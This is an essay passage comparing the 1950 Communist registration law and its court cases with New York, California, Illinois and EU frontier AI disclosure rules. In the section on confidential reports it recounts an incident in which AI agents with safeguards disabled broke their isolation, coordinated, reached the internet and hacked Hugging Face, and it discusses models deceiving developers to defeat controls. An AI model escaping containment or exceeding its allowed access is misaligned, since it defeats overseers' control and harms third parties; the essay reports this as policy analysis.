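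By then some of the organisations had disappeared. The D.C. Circuit decided that if an organisation had truly dissolved after the Board ordered it to register, the court should leave the order suspended indefinitely, without cancelling it or making it final. The Civil Rights Congress also asked the court to drop its case, saying it had dissolved in January 1956. Prettyman (1963) was unconvinced in *Patterson v. Subversive Activities Control Board*. Only three people seem to have attended the dissolution meeting, and the 18 votes came by telegram or proxy. The man in charge of winding it up said that he had put the organisation's books in storage, but that the storage place had since vanished.

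Other orders failed because the evidence was too old. In 1955 the Board ordered an association of Americans who had fought in the Spanish Civil War to register. The Act covered an organisation's current activities, and Prettyman (1963), in *Veterans of Abraham Lincoln Brigade v. Subversive Activities Control Board*, found it "almost startling" how little of the evidence concerned 1950 or later. His court upheld the order anyway, but in 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside because the record was stale.

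It did the same for the American Committee for Protection of Foreign Born, which helped immigrants fight deportation. The Board's case had rested largely on Abner Green, the committee's executive secretary, who died in 1959, the year before the Board issued its order. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government needed "reasonably current" evidence of Communist control. Justice William Douglas objected that Green's deputy had also been a Party member and that the local committees had done much of the work without Green. Douglas may have been right about the committee, but the government had to update its evidence and try again, twelve years after the petition.

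### Bill of attainder and due process

A bill of attainder is a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to pass one. The Party argued in 1961 that the Act was a disguised bill of attainder. It said Congress had a single organisation in mind and had made registration so burdensome that the Party would have to refuse, giving the government a pretext to prosecute it.

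Frankfurter, writing for the majority, conceded that it would be "ingenuous" to deny that Congress had designed the Act to reach the Party's operations. But Congress had declined to pass bills that banned the Party by name. A Senate committee had explained in 1950 that a ban might be unconstitutional and might drive the movement further underground. The Act instead applied to any organisation that met a general description. The Board had to hold a hearing and find that the organisation currently met it, and the courts could review the decision. A registered organisation that changed its ways could apply once a year to come off the register. Frankfurter held that a law was not an attainder if those it covered could escape it by changing what they were doing, even if it covered only one organisation.

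The Party also claimed that Congress had denied it due process by settling much of the case in advance. Congress had declared in the Act that a world Communist movement existed and that a foreign government directed it, and the Party could not dispute either point before the Board. In 1954, with the case still under way, Congress passed the Communist Control Act, which named the Party as an instrument of a conspiracy to overthrow the government.

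Frankfurter treated the 1950 findings as definitions of the foreign government and objectives that Congress meant, which left the Party free to show that it served neither. He also saw no sign that the Board had relied on the 1954 declaration. This second answer is weaker, because the Board's members knew what Congress had declared, and any member who voted in the Party's favour would have been contradicting it.

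The majority ruled only on the duty to register, because the government had not yet applied the passport and employment provisions. Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that the duty could not be separated from the penalties that followed it. He would have accepted a plain registration law, like the one for agents of foreign governments, but he called this Act "a classical bill of attainder". Most of the proof came from Congress's findings, and most of the rest came from an agency without a jury. A member later prosecuted for failing to register could not challenge those findings in court. Chief Justice Earl Warren would have sent the case back yet again because of errors in the handling of evidence. All four dissenters also thought the Act violated the privilege against self-incrimination, the issue that later decided *Albertson*.

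Four years later, in *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Court struck down a law that did name the Party. The 1959 statute made it a crime for a Party member to serve on a union's executive board. Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman and open Communist, had been elected to his local's board. Warren, this time writing for a majority of five, held that Congress could bar people who were likely to start political strikes from union office, but had to describe them in general terms and let someone else decide who fitted the description. Congress had instead declared that all Party members did. Warren contrasted this with the 1950 Act, which had left that decision to the Board and the courts. He also held that a law could be punishment even if its purpose was to prevent future harm. The four dissenters thought Congress could reasonably use Party membership as a proxy for the danger.

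### A law that named AI companies

If Congress declared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dangerous, ordered them to register and barred their employees from federal jobs, the employment bar would closely resemble the rule in *Brown*. Congress would have chosen the companies itself, and an engineer would lose a right because of where she worked, without any tribunal examining whether she or her employer was dangerous. The law would also fail Frankfurter's test, since a company could not escape it by changing how it operated.

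The duty to register, on its own, would probably survive a challenge as a bill of attainder. Only a law that punishes can be a bill of attainder, and courts have been reluctant to find punishment in laws that regulate businesses. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a statute that named Kaspersky Lab, a Russian software company, and barred federal agencies from using its products. In 2024 the same court rejected an attainder challenge to the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on bills of attainder protects corporations.

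A legislature could also single out companies without naming them. A law that covered every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before 2026 would create a closed list, which no company could join or leave. Frankfurter recognised in 1961 that a description of past conduct can work like a name. The state laws avoid this problem because they cover any company that grows large enough, and a company whose revenue falls below $500 million no longer counts as a large frontier developer.

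### Self-measurement and designation

The state laws need no equivalent of the Board because developers apply the two thresholds themselves. If a developer disagreed with the state about whether it met them, a court would probably settle the question only when the state tried to penalise the developer for not filing. A developer that wrongly concludes it is not covered is breaking the law from the start, whereas under the 1950 Act the Party could stay off the register until the Attorney General had proved his case.

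Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model measures its own training computation and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can submit arguments with its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the model remains in the regulated class. The Act does not provide for a public hearing of the kind the Board held, and it does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the arguments.

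The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, results on tests of ability and number of users. For instance, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider that objects can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, but must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts. The criteria do not concern anybody's opinions, but officials need judgement to weigh them, so designation is the nearest counterpart in AI law to what the Board did.

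The two systems differ in which side delay hurts. The Party avoided the Act's disabilities for as long as it could keep appealing. A provider whose model is over the EU threshold must assess and reduce the model's risks while it argues that it should not have to. For a large company this may mean some unnecessary testing. If the 1950 Act had worked this way, Party members would have lost their passports and jobs in 1953, under an order that the Supreme Court sent back three years later.

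### Twenty-nine months at the current pace of AI

A procedure as slow as the Board's would be nearly useless for judging AI models. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. The Board took 29 months to issue its first order against the Party, long enough for about eight doublings:

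29 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 8, and 2^8 = 256

If the best model could complete one-hour tasks when the government filed a petition, and the trend continued, the best model on the day of the order could complete tasks of about 256 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The trend may well not last that long. But even if the doubling time were four times longer, task length would still quadruple before the order.

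The government's evidence would then be out of date, as its evidence about Abner Green was. It would show what a company's model could do more than two years earlier, and the company could answer that it had withdrawn that model and built safer ones. A court that followed the 1965 decisions might send the case back for newer evidence, which could also be out of date by the time anyone ruled on it. Evidence about the company itself, such as how well it protects its model weights, would probably stay current for longer.

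However, a hearing about AI could take less than 29 months. The Board spent 14 months hearing testimony because it had to infer hidden foreign control from decades of meetings, letters and speeches. A tribunal that only had to decide whether a developer had used more than 10^26 operations could rely on the company's computing records and a few expert witnesses, and might finish in weeks. If a legislature wanted officials to judge how dangerous a developer was, it would probably have to set them a short deadline and let their decision take effect during any appeal. These measures would be reasonable if a wrongly covered company only had to file a statement, but not if its employees lost their passports or jobs in the meantime.

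## What must be filed and who can read it

A Communist organisation that registered under the 1950 Act would have had to tell the Attorney General who its people were and where its money came from, and nearly all of this would have gone on a public register. In New York's disclosure statement, a large AI developer must give little more than its addresses, its major owners and three contacts. It must disclose far more about its models in separate documents, some of which it publishes and others that only officials can read.

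A published safety plan informs the public, a confidential incident report informs a regulator, and a list of members' home addresses identifies individuals. The list is the most useful of these to a government that wants to impose legal disabilities on members, because an official can't refuse someone a passport without knowing who they are.

| Item | 1950 Act | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
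| Organisation | Name and main address (public) | All business names, main address, New York offices (list of filers public) |
| People in charge | Every officer of the past 12 months, with address and duties (public) | Three contacts (details not published) |
| Members or owners | Every member of the past 12 months, for action organisations only (public) | Owners of 5% or more, or 50% if publicly traded (publication unclear) |
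| Other names | All aliases of listed officers and members (public) | None for individuals |
| Money | All income and spending, with sources and purposes (public) | None |
| Equipment | Printing presses and duplicators, from 1954 (public) | None |
| Safety plans and test results | None | Safety framework and transparency reports (public, with redactions) |
| Risks from internal use | None | Summary every three months (confidential) |
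| Incidents | None | Report within 72 hours (confidential) |
| Renewal | Every year | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes |

### The registration statement of 1950

Under section 7(d), an action organisation's registration statement had to include the name and last-known address of everyone who had been a member at any time in the previous twelve months. A typist who joined the Party in January and resigned in March would still have to be listed if the Party registered that December.

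Communist fronts had to account for all the money they received and its sources, but they did not have to list their members. The Attorney General could decide how detailed the accounts should be. If he had required every donor's name, a person who gave five dollars to a tenants' group that the Board considered a front would have been named in a public file.

The organisation had to supply every other name that each listed officer or member used or had ever used. Read literally, this included a married woman's maiden name. Many Communists had a party name, often to protect their jobs, and the rule would have let an investigator match it to a legal name.

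In 1954 Congress added printing equipment to the information an organisation had to file. The organisation had to list its presses, typesetting machines, mimeographs and any other device capable of producing printed matter, including those belonging to its officers and members, even a duplicating machine kept at home. The list could help an investigator trace a leaflet but would be of little use in finding a spy.

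The statement did not have to include anything about espionage, sabotage or instructions from Moscow, although these were the dangers Congress described in its findings. The required information makes more sense as a means of enforcing the Act's restrictions. For example, a defence plant needed members' names to know whom it could not employ.

A registered organisation had to file the same information again by 1 February each year. It also had to keep financial records and, if it was an action organisation, the names and addresses of members and of people who "actively participate" in its activities, who could include non-members. The organisation did not have to file the non-members' names, but it had to keep a list of them that officials might later try to obtain.

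### Public inspection and the right to contest a listing

The Attorney General had to keep two registers open to the public, one for action organisations and one for fronts, containing their full registration statements and annual reports. He also had to send the President and Congress a yearly report with the names and addresses of listed members.

Congress gave some protection to people whom an organisation listed wrongly. The Attorney General had to write to everyone named as an officer or member, and could not make a name public until 60 days after sending the letter. A person who denied belonging could ask him to investigate and remove the name. If he refused, or did nothing for five months, the person could petition the Board.

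Suppose a dentist received his letter in early March and wrote back on 15 March to say that he had never joined. If the Attorney General did not act on his request, the dentist could go to the Board on 15 August. But the ban on publishing his name would expire on 15 September, six months after his request, even if the Board had not decided. If the Attorney General refused his request earlier, the dentist would still have only about a month, because the Attorney General could publish his name 30 days after notifying him of the refusal.

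While the delay kept a person's name private, the employment and passport rules in sections 5 and 6 did not apply to them. The dentist would therefore have kept his passport rights until September. After that, his patients might have been able to read the listing while the Board was still hearing his case.

No organisation ever filed a list, so these protections were never tested, and how well they would have worked is a guess. A month was very little time for a board that heard evidence for 14 months in its first case, although a dispute about one man's membership would have been much simpler.

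Some of the information in the public register addressed Congress's complaint that fronts raised money by deceiving donors. A person thinking of giving to a front could have looked up its officers and backers first. The home address of every ordinary Party member would hardly have helped with that decision, but it would have been useful to an employer or a hostile neighbour.

### New York's disclosure statement

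New York requires much less information in its statement. Under section 1428 of the General Business Law, as the New York State Senate publishes it, a large frontier developer must give all the names under which it does business, its main address, the address of each office in the state, and three contacts to answer official inquiries. It does not have to list its employees, directors, customers or models.

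The main personal information required is about owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is someone who enjoys the benefits of owning shares, even if the shares are in another name. A private laboratory with three investors holding 12%, 6% and 4.9% would name the first two but not the third, nor any staff with smaller stakes.

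The threshold rises to 50% if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. Google's filing would presumably name its parent, Alphabet, and no individual. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes but far less than half of its shares, so they would probably not appear. Section 1428 gives no reason for asking about owners. An official could use the answers to spot a foreign government's stake or work out which companies count as affiliates, but the 50% rule makes the answers less useful for the largest technology firms.

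It is unclear whether the public will be able to see the list of owners. Apart from the list of filers, section 1428 does not require the state to publish the statement or to keep it secret. The law exempts incident reports and reports on internal use from New York's public-records law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request the ownership information, and the state would have to decide whether an ordinary exemption, such as the one for personal privacy, applied.

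A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that receives it, so the office can apparently ask for more than the items listed in the statute. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking power of the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, as broad. New York could perhaps add a question about data centres by changing a form, whereas Congress had to pass an amendment in 1954 to add printing presses to the Communist registration statement.

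The department opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. Eight days after the portal opened, EconoTimes did not name any company that had registered.

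The office is new and probably still small. It made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A small staff should be able to check a dozen lists of owners without difficulty, but the technical reports it will also receive are likely to be harder to check.

### Safety documents that anyone can read

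The public will learn much more from two documents that developers post on their own websites. New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026) obliges each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

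The other document is a transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Many companies already publish similar information in a "system card" or "model card", which the law accepts if it contains the required items.

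A developer may remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those reasons for removal allow, and keep the full text for five years. The provision does not require anyone to approve the redactions beforehand or the developer to send the office a complete copy.

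For example, a company might test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The company has a good reason to withhold the model's best answers, because publishing them would help the people the test was meant to guard against. Avoiding commercial embarrassment is a worse reason, and it could lead the company to withhold the fact that the model exceeded the company's own danger threshold. A reader of the published version may find it hard to tell which reason explains a redacted passage.

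The developer must follow its framework, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published commitments or makes a materially misleading statement about them. This gives the public document some force, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A company that commits to testing every model weekly takes on more legal risk than one that promises to test "as appropriate". The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the developer.

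AEI regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three state laws. Publishing the frameworks lets outside researchers compare them and criticise weak ones, which a small state office might not have time to do.

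### Reports that only officials can read

The published documents will leave out some of the most important information. Companies often run models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

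According to the bill text from the New York State Senate, a large developer must send the office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless the two agree on another schedule. The office must let only authorised staff see the summaries.

The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so how much the office learns depends partly on how often and how thoroughly a company assesses the risk. A company can't ignore internal risks, because its framework must explain how it assesses and manages them, and the company must comply with that framework. But the office receives the company's summary of its own work, and the reporting section doesn't require the company to attach the underlying tests.

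Incident reports have a shorter deadline. Any frontier developer, large or not, must notify the office within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not name the engineers responsible. A developer may correct the report later, which is sensible because three days will often be too short to establish what went wrong.

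The definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most advanced model but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, the theft would probably not be a critical safety incident. That seems a serious gap, because the state would want to know about the theft before anyone is harmed.

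The Hugging Face episode might also have fallen outside the definition if New York's law had been in force. Narayan's account mentions no deaths or injuries. One remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. That exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking but the agents were not supposed to break out. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception against OpenAI, and finding an unintended communication channel might not be enough.

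Both kinds of report are exempt from New York's public-records law, but the office can share them with other government bodies. It must consider sending them to the state attorney general, who enforces the act, so an incident report can reach the lawyers who might sue the company that wrote it. EconoTimes reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

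The office's annual reports will include anonymised, combined information about incidents. The public may learn little from this at first, because with only a few developers and perhaps one incident in a year, the office would have to describe the event vaguely to keep readers from guessing the company. Narayan suggests sharing the confidential reports among states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would let more officials see the information without making it public.

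### How California, Illinois and the European Union differ

California keeps no list of filers, but Morrison Foerster describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports the state requires as identical to New York's. The largest practical difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which in California is 15 days after discovery. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says all frontier developers must report incidents, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says only large ones must. The statute's wording, "a frontier developer", supports Mayer Brown's reading.

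California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel for submitting them. The state can share an incident report with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the public can't obtain it under the California Public Records Act.

California's lawmakers considered requiring more disclosure than they finally did. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that amendments replaced public risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. The amendments also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. New York has the same limits. There is a reasonable case for keeping details of an unreleased model secret, but it is a weaker reason not to tell a regulator about a near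 miss in confidence.

Illinois's law is closer to New York's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a published list of filers and a similar disclosure statement, which companies must renew every year instead of every two. Developers in Illinois must send incident reports to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, whereas in New York the oversight office decides whether to pass them on.

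From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must check whether the company has followed its safety framework, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general, so regulators will not automatically see everything the auditor wrote. Still, Illinois's law is the only one of the three state laws that requires someone outside the company to check its account every year.

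The European Union gives its regulator more information and the public somewhat less. A provider must notify the European Commission that a model has crossed the computing threshold, keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and energy use, and hand it over on request. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay". It must also publish a summary of the material used to train the model, which is more useful to copyright holders than to people worried about catastrophe. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

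A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, fills in the details for companies that sign it. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and publish shortened versions only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The five-day rule expressly covers the theft of model weights, which New York's definition mostly misses.

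### The federal order of 2023 and the proposal for a model registry

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law passed in the same month as the McCarran Act, to require reports from AI developers. Any company developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

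The order also required reports on large computing clusters, including their location and power. Like the 1954 rule about printing presses, it required an inventory of equipment. But a press is a means of publishing opinions, and the Communist list extended to machines in members' homes. A cluster large enough to meet the order's threshold is very expensive and has an obvious connection with the ability to train a powerful model. Commerce would have learned from the reports where such training could happen, but not what anybody believed.

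In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the federal government does not currently regulate the development of frontier models. If the federal government adopts a sufficiently strict incident-reporting rule, New York's law allows its office to accept compliance with that rule in place of the state's own.

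Three months before Biden's order, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Hadfield was a law professor, Cuéllar was Carnegie's president and O'Reilly was a technology publisher. They wanted developers to register their largest models and tell the government in confidence how they had built them and what the models could do. Cuéllar later helped lead the group whose report influenced California's law. In 2024 Hadfield and three colleagues developed the idea in *AI Model Registries*, which recommended collecting each model's architecture, its size, and the data and computing power used to train it.

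Such a registry would list models, whereas New York's will list companies. A list of companies is easier to maintain, because a developer may release several models between renewals, but it reveals less. OpenAI's filing will include its office addresses, which are already public, but not a model it has begun training. The state office may first learn of that model from a confidential summary of internal risks, or from the transparency report OpenAI publishes when it releases the model. Biden's order would have required notice at the planning stage, when a regulator could still ask how the company intended to secure the weights.

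A model registry would be a valuable target for thieves because it would describe every advanced model in a single government database. But the proposal requires only technical facts and a responsible contact. It could give regulators much more information than New York's disclosure statement does without adding any employee's name.

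## When compelled disclosure deters speech and association

People may avoid joining a group or speaking candidly if the law will expose them for it, even when it forbids neither. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Partly for this reason, the First Amendment limits what the government can make people disclose. The limits are strict for disclosing who belongs to a political group and much looser for disclosing facts about a company's product. So New York's demand for the names of a developer's large shareholders would probably survive a challenge, but a law that made developers give opinions about catastrophic risk might not.

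### Why the NAACP could keep its list and the Party could not

In 1956 Alabama sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because it had not complied with a law requiring out-of-state corporations to register. The NAACP offered to register but refused to hand over the names of its ordinary members, and a state court fined it $100,000. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state could not force it to hand over the list. The state wanted to prove that the NAACP was doing business in Alabama, which the NAACP had already admitted, so the names would have added almost nothing.

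The Communist Party relied on this ruling three years later, when it challenged the order to register. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, agreed that making a group name its members could violate their freedom of association. But he went on to weigh the harm to members against the public value of the information.

Frankfurter found that in the earlier cases the information demanded had little to do with the government's purpose. For instance, Little Rock had demanded the names of NAACP contributors under a tax on businesses, though nobody had shown that the NAACP's branches owed the tax. In the Party's case, he thought secrecy was itself the danger, because Congress had found that secrecy let Communists win support under false pretences. The Court accepted that finding without re-examining it.

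Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, conceded that people on the Communist Party's list might face as much public hostility as NAACP members did. But he held that hostility alone was not enough to bar disclosure when anonymity also served to "cover over a foreign-directed conspiracy". Congress already required lobbyists, campaign committees and foreign agents to name their backers, and in 1928 the Court had upheld a New York law aimed at the Ku Klux Klan's membership lists. Justice William Douglas, who dissented on other grounds, agreed with the majority on this point.

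The majority upheld every item on the registration form. It allowed the government to ask for the past year's members because the Party could otherwise have emptied its list just before filing. It also upheld the requirement to list printing presses, since reporting a press did not stop anyone from using it. Frankfurter denied that Congress could now impose the same duties on any unpopular group, because the Act covered only organisations controlled by one foreign power.

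Frankfurter's reasoning supports disclosing the Party's officers and accounts much more strongly than it supports disclosing its ordinary members, whose home addresses would hardly have helped a potential donor. He left the choice of method to Congress and did not ask whether a shorter list would have been enough.

Justice Hugo Black also thought the Act violated the First Amendment. He had defended the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1943, but he argued that an organisation registering under the 1950 Act was accepting Congress's description of it as part of a treasonous conspiracy. Each day's delay in registering was a separate offence carrying up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, so Black calculated that an officer who filed 30 days late could face 150 years and $300,000.

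Black compared the Act with a British law of 1799 that suppressed radical societies and strictly regulated printing presses. Parliament had accused the societies of conspiring with France, but their main demands included universal suffrage and annual sessions of Parliament. Black doubted that the Court could strike down such a law if it had to accept the legislature's account of the conspiracy.

Black also wanted to weigh the duty to register together with its penalties, which the majority had declined to do. His approach is better for judging deterrence, because someone deciding whether to join the Party in 1961 would have thought about losing a job as well as having their name on file.

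### The label on Communist mail

Section 10 of the Act, one of the provisions the majority left undecided, controlled how a Communist organisation could address the public. Once an organisation had registered, or was under a final order to do so, any publication it mailed for circulation to two or more people had to carry the words "Disseminated by [name], a Communist organization", as did the envelope. A similar announcement had to precede any radio or television programme it sponsored.

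The label identified a leaflet's source, which could help readers judge the leaflet. But the postman, the neighbours and anyone else who saw the envelope could also learn who received such material. A schoolteacher who subscribed to a Party magazine out of curiosity might well have cancelled the subscription.

The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure on readers in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a 1962 federal law, the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down because people would hesitate to tell the government that they wanted such material. The Knight Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* describes this as the Court's first decision to overturn an act of Congress on First Amendment grounds, and its first to clearly protect listeners' rights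 independently of the speaker's.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a milder label by 5 to 3 in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain. The Foreign Agents Registration Act classed them as "political propaganda" because a foreign government's agency distributed them and they might influence American policy. Keene produced an opinion poll and a political analyst's statement to show that the description could lose him votes. The Court accepted that he had shown a real risk of injury, which gave him the right to sue, but it ruled against him. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the statute defined "propaganda" neutrally, covered friendly and hostile governments alike and did not stop anyone from showing the films. The notice accompanying each film named the distributor and its foreign principal but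 did not contain the word "propaganda".

Section 10 would have been harder to defend on this reasoning, because it required the damaging word to appear on the envelope and applied to a single political movement. In the same Act, Congress had accused that movement of terrorism and sabotage.

New York's published list of large frontier developers is closer to the notice on Keene's films, because it states a fact about a company's size. If the legislature renamed it a list of "dangerous AI developers", companies would file the same information, but each would be helping to publish an accusation against itself. A court would then have more reason to ask whether the state was informing customers or condemning the company.

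### Donor lists since 2021

The Supreme Court has since become less willing to accept broad demands for names. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, usually those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The state promised to keep the names confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down the requirement 6 to 3.

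Howe (2021), in *Divided court invalidates California donor disclosure rules*, explains the test that Chief Justice John Roberts applied, called exacting scrutiny. The government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest. It must tailor the demand narrowly to the problem, but it need not choose the least restrictive method. Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that only three justices settled on this standard, while Justice Clarence Thomas wanted a stricter one and two others left the question open.

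California said it needed the names to investigate charity fraud. But it collected them from tens of thousands of charities each year, nearly all of which it had no reason to suspect, and it could not point to a case where having the list in advance had helped. Roberts found "a dramatic mismatch" between the state's purpose and its method. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that challengers should normally have to prove that a law burdens them before a court demands narrow tailoring, according to the ABA Journal's *Donor disclosure requirement violates First Amendment rights of association, SCOTUS rules*. Her objection matters for charities whose donors would be happy to be named.

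In April 2026 the Court went further in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a group of five anti-abortion pregnancy centres for the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of many of their donors, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *9-0 US Supreme Court* (2026), a press release from the centres' lawyers. The lower courts dismissed the centres' challenge because no state court had yet ordered the centres to comply. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, explain that the subpoena itself was an injury, because donors might stay away as soon as the state asked for their names. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) traces the reasoning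 back to *NAACP v. Alabama*.

The Court has never formally overruled its 1961 decision, but the demand for the Party's membership list would be harder to defend under this test. The government would have to explain why it needed every ordinary member's address when it could have asked only about officers and large donors. It would probably answer that it needed the addresses to enforce the bans on jobs and passports, and a court would then have to judge those bans as well.

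### The tests that apply to companies

A company that sells a product has a weaker claim to a right to withhold information. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use when a law requires a company to publish information. The table includes these tests and the one for compelled disclosure of donor lists.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
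|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Exacting scrutiny | Demands for members' or donors' names | A substantial relation to an important interest, and narrow tailoring |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
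| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

The most lenient test is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because a business has little legitimate interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells. Many courts later applied the same test to other product disclosures, including cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat.

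*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the test harder to meet. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for the clinics and declined to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" subject. Businesses now argue that scientific disputes count as controversies too. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

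Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more relevant to AI laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the judges blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar material. They suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing moderation policies, but they applied strict scrutiny to this law because its categories forced companies to take positions on politically charged questions. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements.

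The other decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and explain how they would reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content. The court did so even though the assessments were to go to the attorney general on request and the law kept them from the public.

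### xAI's suit over training data

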